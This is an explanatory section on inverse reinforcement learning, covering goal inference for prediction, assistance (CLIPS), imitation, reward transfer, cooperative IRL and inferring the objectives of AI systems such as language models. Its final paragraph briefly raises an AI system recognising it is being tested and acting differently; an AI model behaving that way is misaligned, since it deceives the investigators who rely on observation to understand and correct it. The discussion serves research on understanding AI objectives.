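These systems can't select an explanation that was never proposed, however well it would have scored. If each proposal independently has a 2% chance of being right, a pool of 20 contains the right one only about a third of the time. Feedback from the planner can improve the odds in later rounds, but a language model is likely to suggest common purposes before strange ones. The planner's vocabulary also limits which goals can be proposed. Zandonati and colleagues' robot can pick things up, move them and put them down, so no program can express the goal of wiping the table. The system turns its scores into weights that sum to one across the programs in the pool. Even if every program is wrong, one still ranks highest, as with a closed list of goals.

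## What each result can be used for

How accurate an inferred goal or reward function must be depends on whether the observer wants to predict the agent's next steps, help it, imitate it, or train another system on its objective. A wrong inference can still be good enough. For example, if Zandonati and colleagues' robot wrongly infers that somebody wanted "these two things in the pot", it will still tidy correctly in any kitchen where the spatula and the brush are the only utensils.

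### Predicting the next steps

Predicting what someone will do in familiar surroundings requires the least, because a policy is enough. An observer who has inferred goals rather than a policy needs the probability of each goal, which the optimal goal set doesn't provide. If the woman in the eleven-room building could be going to room I or room K, the observer can use the set to predict her next turn only where the routes to both rooms are the same.

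A method that predicts single steps well may still predict whole journeys badly. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) compares several IRL methods on Arctic shipping routes and finds that ranking them by likelihood gives a different order from ranking them by complete routes. Adversarial IRL produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. Maximum causal entropy IRL produced the most realistic routes, which had 77% of the correct length and were at most 45.6 km from the real ones. In the six journeys that the paper illustrates, they followed the right corridor but never stopped at the destination. They would be useful for predicting which strait a ship will take, but much less useful for predicting its arrival in port.

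### Helping the agent now

A helper often has to act before it is sure of the person's goal, so it needs to know how likely each goal is and how much work each of its actions would leave the person under each goal. Suppose somebody wants either a blue gem or a green one, and a helper can unlock one of two doors for her. The table gives the number of steps she would then need.

| Assistant's action | If she wants blue (probability 0.6) | If she wants green (probability 0.4) | Expected steps |
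|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the near door | 4 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Unlock the far door | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The far door is the better choice, even though the near door is better for the more probable goal. If the probability of blue were above 0.75, the near door would be the better choice. An observer who knows only that both goals are possible can't make this decision. An assistant that copied the person's policy would go after the same gem as her, and a reward function learned from her behaviour over many months may not indicate which gem she wants today.

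Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, apply this rule in a system called CLIPS, which also uses what the person says. "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous if there are three red keys, but the direction she is walking in may show which one she needs. CLIPS works as follows:

1. For each goal, a planner works out a joint policy for the person and the assistant, with the softmax rule over their actions.
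2. The system lists the commands that this policy might lead her to give. A command mentions only a few important actions, such as handing over a key.
3. A language model estimates how probable her actual words are for each command, and the system adds up the results.
4. The system multiplies this by the probability of her movements and combines it with the prior by Bayes' rule.
5. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

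In step 4, the assistant has to ignore its own movements. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it would treat that as evidence that her goal is one she needs no help with.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems with doors, keys and four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each. The table compares the full system with versions that use only one kind of evidence. Plan lengths are relative to the full system's.

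| Evidence | Gems: probability of the true goal | Gems: plan length | Household: probability of the true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

Inferring the goal from actions alone was hardly better than guessing among the four gems. An assistant that followed the instructions literally, without inferring a goal, needed plans about one and a half times as long as the full system's. The average judgments of 100 people on the gem problems correlated with the system's at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for how to help.

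The size of the advantage depends on the problems, which the researchers designed to vary in how much the actions and words revealed. The person being helped was also simulated, and followed the joint policy that CLIPS assumes unless the assistant clearly wasn't following it. A real person might not have planned the assistant's part at all. The paper also reports that GPT-4V did poorly, but that model is several generations old and received only the last frame of each animation, so the result doesn't show how well current models would do.

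CLIPS cannot ask questions. In the example with the two doors, asking "which gem?" would take one step and lower the expected total to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 + 1 = 5.8, slightly better than the far door. Even if CLIPS could ask, a question would look like a wasted step, because its rule values each action as if the goal would become known immediately afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over the assistant's own future beliefs, which would give information a value. They also note that considering every goal in turn, as the system does, becomes impractical when there are very many goals.

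### Imitating the agent

An imitator needs a policy. A goal doesn't specify how the agent reaches it, and that may be what the imitator has to copy, as with the five driving styles that Abbeel and Ng taught their program. The imitator can derive a policy from a reward function, even if it isn't the agent's true reward function.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee follows from the feature counts μ and the true reward weights w:

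|learner's total reward − expert's total reward| = |w · (μ of learner − μ of expert)| ≤ |w| × |μ of learner − μ of expert|

In the three rooms, the expert's counts were 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Suppose the learner stays slightly longer in B, so its counts are 1, 1 and 8. The distance between the two lists is 0.14. For any weights w of length at most 1, the learner's total reward is then within 0.14 of the expert's. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the learner only has to match it.

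The observer has to estimate the expert's counts from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number is enough:

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε the loss the observer will tolerate, γ the discount factor and δ the acceptable probability of failure. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerated loss of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,900 demonstrations, which allows for the worst case. On a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's learner performed nearly as well as the expert after a few demonstrations, far fewer than simple copying needed.

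The feature counts all come from one environment, and the guarantee holds only there. Suppose the expert's true rewards for A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and 1. The learner's weights were −9, 0.9 and 8.1, which reproduced the original journey but wrongly ranked B above A. If C then closes while both are in A, the expert stays there and collects a discounted total of 5. The learner, if it plans again with its weights, moves to B and collects 0.5.

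If the environment stays the same, recovering a reward function may bring no benefit. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares adversarial IRL with generative adversarial imitation learning, which learns only a policy. With 50 demonstrations of each task, adversarial IRL scored lower on a four-legged walker (1,239 to 1,359) and higher on a two-legged runner (1,840 to 1,643). The paper describes the overall difference as negligible.

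### Training another system on the objective

A robot on wheels can't copy how a person climbs stairs, but it can look for its own way to the same room. It needs an objective that doesn't depend on the demonstrator's body or surroundings. A goal is enough if reaching it is all that matters and somebody supplies the costs. Otherwise, the robot needs a reward function, and one like the route reward won't work.

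Adversarial IRL separates its reward term from a shaping term so that the learned reward can be reused when the environment's transition probabilities change. For the same reason, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine recommend letting the reward depend only on the state. They first tested this on random MDPs with 16 states, only one of which had a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it under new transition probabilities performed optimally. When the reward could also depend on the action, the method instead learned how good each action had been in the old environment, and an agent trained on that did little better than one acting at random.

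The researchers then ran two harder tests. In the first, they moved a wall in a maze to block the old route, so the agent had to go round the other side. In the second, they disabled and shrank the front two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant", so it needed a new gait. The table shows average scores over five runs in the changed environments. Higher scores are better.

| What the new agent received | Maze | Ant |
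|---|---|---|
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| A learned reward for states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| A learned reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| The imitator's policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the learned state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. In the ant task, it was enough for the ant to turn round and crawl forwards on its hind legs, but the ant scored only about 41% of what it scored with the true reward.

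Later researchers have had mixed results. *f-IRL* (2020) repeats the ant test, reports that its own runs of adversarial IRL couldn't match the published performance, and uses the original figures for comparison. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces some of the failures to the algorithm that trains the imitator. Several groups had switched to soft actor-critic, which gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. The learned reward then contains a term that depends on how varied the best policy was in the old environment. The paper recommends learning the reward with an algorithm that has no such bonus, and using soft actor-critic only to train the new agent.

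Zhang and colleagues also found a gap in the original theory, which required only that chains of links connect all the states. Their counterexample has three states. From the middle one, the agent moves to any of the three with equal probability, and it can't leave the other two. All three states are linked, but the method can't separate the reward from the dynamics. The clearest case is when chance alone decides where the agent goes, because the agent then never makes a choice and nobody can infer its preferences from its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter condition on the transition probabilities, but concede that nobody can check it when those probabilities are unknown.

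In the Arctic shipping study, new agents were also trained on fixed, learned rewards and tested on held-out destinations. Agents using the reward from adversarial IRL arrived in 59% of attempts, compared with 9% for random movement. Those using a version with a separate state-only reward did best, at 81%. But agents trained on the signal from generative adversarial imitation learning, which isn't meant to yield a reusable reward, arrived in 62% of attempts, with a wide spread between runs. In theory this signal should work badly, because the discriminator gives every action the same score once the imitation is perfect. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) argues that such signals depend on the imitator's policy as well as on the environment. Changing the destination may be a milder test than removing a pair of the agent's legs.

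A reward learned from demonstrations in several environments transfers more dependably. Cao and colleagues' result on two environments assumed that the observer knows the expert's whole policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that conditions like theirs aren't enough when the observer has only demonstrations, and gives a stronger requirement on how much the environments must differ for the reward to transfer to any environment. If the environment changes only slightly, one expert can be enough.

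An observer who can choose the environments should choose those where the agent's behaviour is most sensitive to whatever is still unknown. Suppose a woman chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1 and dislikes a flight of stairs as much as three extra steps, and the observer wants to measure that dislike. In a building where the lift is three steps out of her way, she takes the stairs half the time, and a slightly stronger dislike would visibly change that. Where the lift is ten steps out of her way, she takes the stairs 99.9% of the time and would still almost always take them if she disliked them rather more. One choice in the first building is as informative as about 270 in the second.

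*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. Which environments are informative depends on the reward, which is unknown at first, so the algorithm begins by collecting demonstrations from each environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it requests the next demonstration in the environment expected to add the most information relative to what has already been collected. In the paper's tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods for an equally transferable reward. This is helpful in a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time. The method assumes that the observer knows the relevant features and how random the expert is. An error in the assumed randomness adds a corresponding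 error to the result.

### When the person knows she is being observed

So far the demonstrator has acted as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants a robot to learn from her has a reason to act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot therefore tries to satisfy her desires without adopting them as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for her.

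In one example, a woman needs paperclips and staples, and a robot helps make them. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally probable. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she simply makes whatever is most valuable to her.

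| She makes | Value of her items | The robot infers | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she were alone, making two staples would be best, but doing so makes her preference look much stronger than it is. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10. At the best joint solution of the game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An ordinary IRL observer would expect her to do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

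Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried this on a grid with several places of different value. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. An instructive one also visits other good places. Their program finds such demonstrations by searching for a path that earns a fair amount of reward and has feature counts close to those the robot would expect under the true reward. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, a robot using maximum entropy IRL acted better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. It did best when it modelled the demonstrator as making a moderate amount of error. If it modelled the demonstrator as perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path, and if it modelled the demonstrator as random, it learned nothing.

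A program played the human in these tests, and it knew how the robot would interpret each path. People may teach less skilfully, or misjudge what the robot will conclude. The joint solution also requires both players to coordinate their strategies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic with a person. Computing the joint solution was at first practical only for small problems. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their method also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational, and teaching still emerged in the larger problems it could solve.

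### Inferring the objectives of AI systems

The observed agent can itself be an AI system. A language model, for example, fits into an MDP if the text so far is the state and the next token (a word or part of one) is the action. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this to recover a reward for every token from a model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The paper proves that, without discounting, this training is equivalent to a form of IRL. If the model follows the softmax rule with β = 1, then

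log P(token | text so far) = reward of the token + V(text with the token) − V(text so far)

where V is the total the model can expect from that point, allowing for its own randomness. The V terms are potential shaping, so the log probabilities rank complete answers to the same question correctly, provided the softmax assumption holds. The paper subtracts a baseline and uses the result as the objective for further training. A reward for each token is convenient there, because the program can tell which part of a long answer to reinforce.

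The result is weaker as an account of what the model is pursuing. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. The method infers that the model values "Sydney" 0.4 more than "Canberra". But the model may just as well be trying to give the correct answer and be misinformed, like the woman who looked for coffee in room K. The formula gives high rewards to whatever the model tends to do, which is close to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived explanations. If further training on this reward improves the model, that is evidence that the reward is useful, but not that the model was pursuing it.

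*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the inferred reward easier to examine. A language model writes candidate reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they explain a set of expert trajectories. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, instruction-following in a grid world and Android phone tasks. They checked the rewards by training new agents on them and comparing those agents with others that had learned by imitation or from the true reward. A person can read the code and see whether it rewards having coffee or being in room K. But the place reward and the route reward would both take only a few lines, so legible code doesn't show which of them the agent has. The check also relied on benchmarks where the true reward was known, and someone investigating an unfamiliar AI system wouldn't know it.

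*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using IRL to probe the reward models that developers train on human feedback and use to train language models. It also proposes using models of how people infer one another's goals as a benchmark for such rewards. This benchmark would test whether a reward matches what people would infer under a given set of assumptions, which could differ from what the language model has learned to pursue.

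Unlike somebody who studies people, an investigator of an AI system can restart it in the same state thousands of times, change one feature of the environment and record how its choices shift. This makes the experiments with several environments much more practical. However, if the system can recognise that it is being tested and acts differently as a result, the investigator faces the problem of the paperclips again, without the assurance that the demonstrator wants to be understood.
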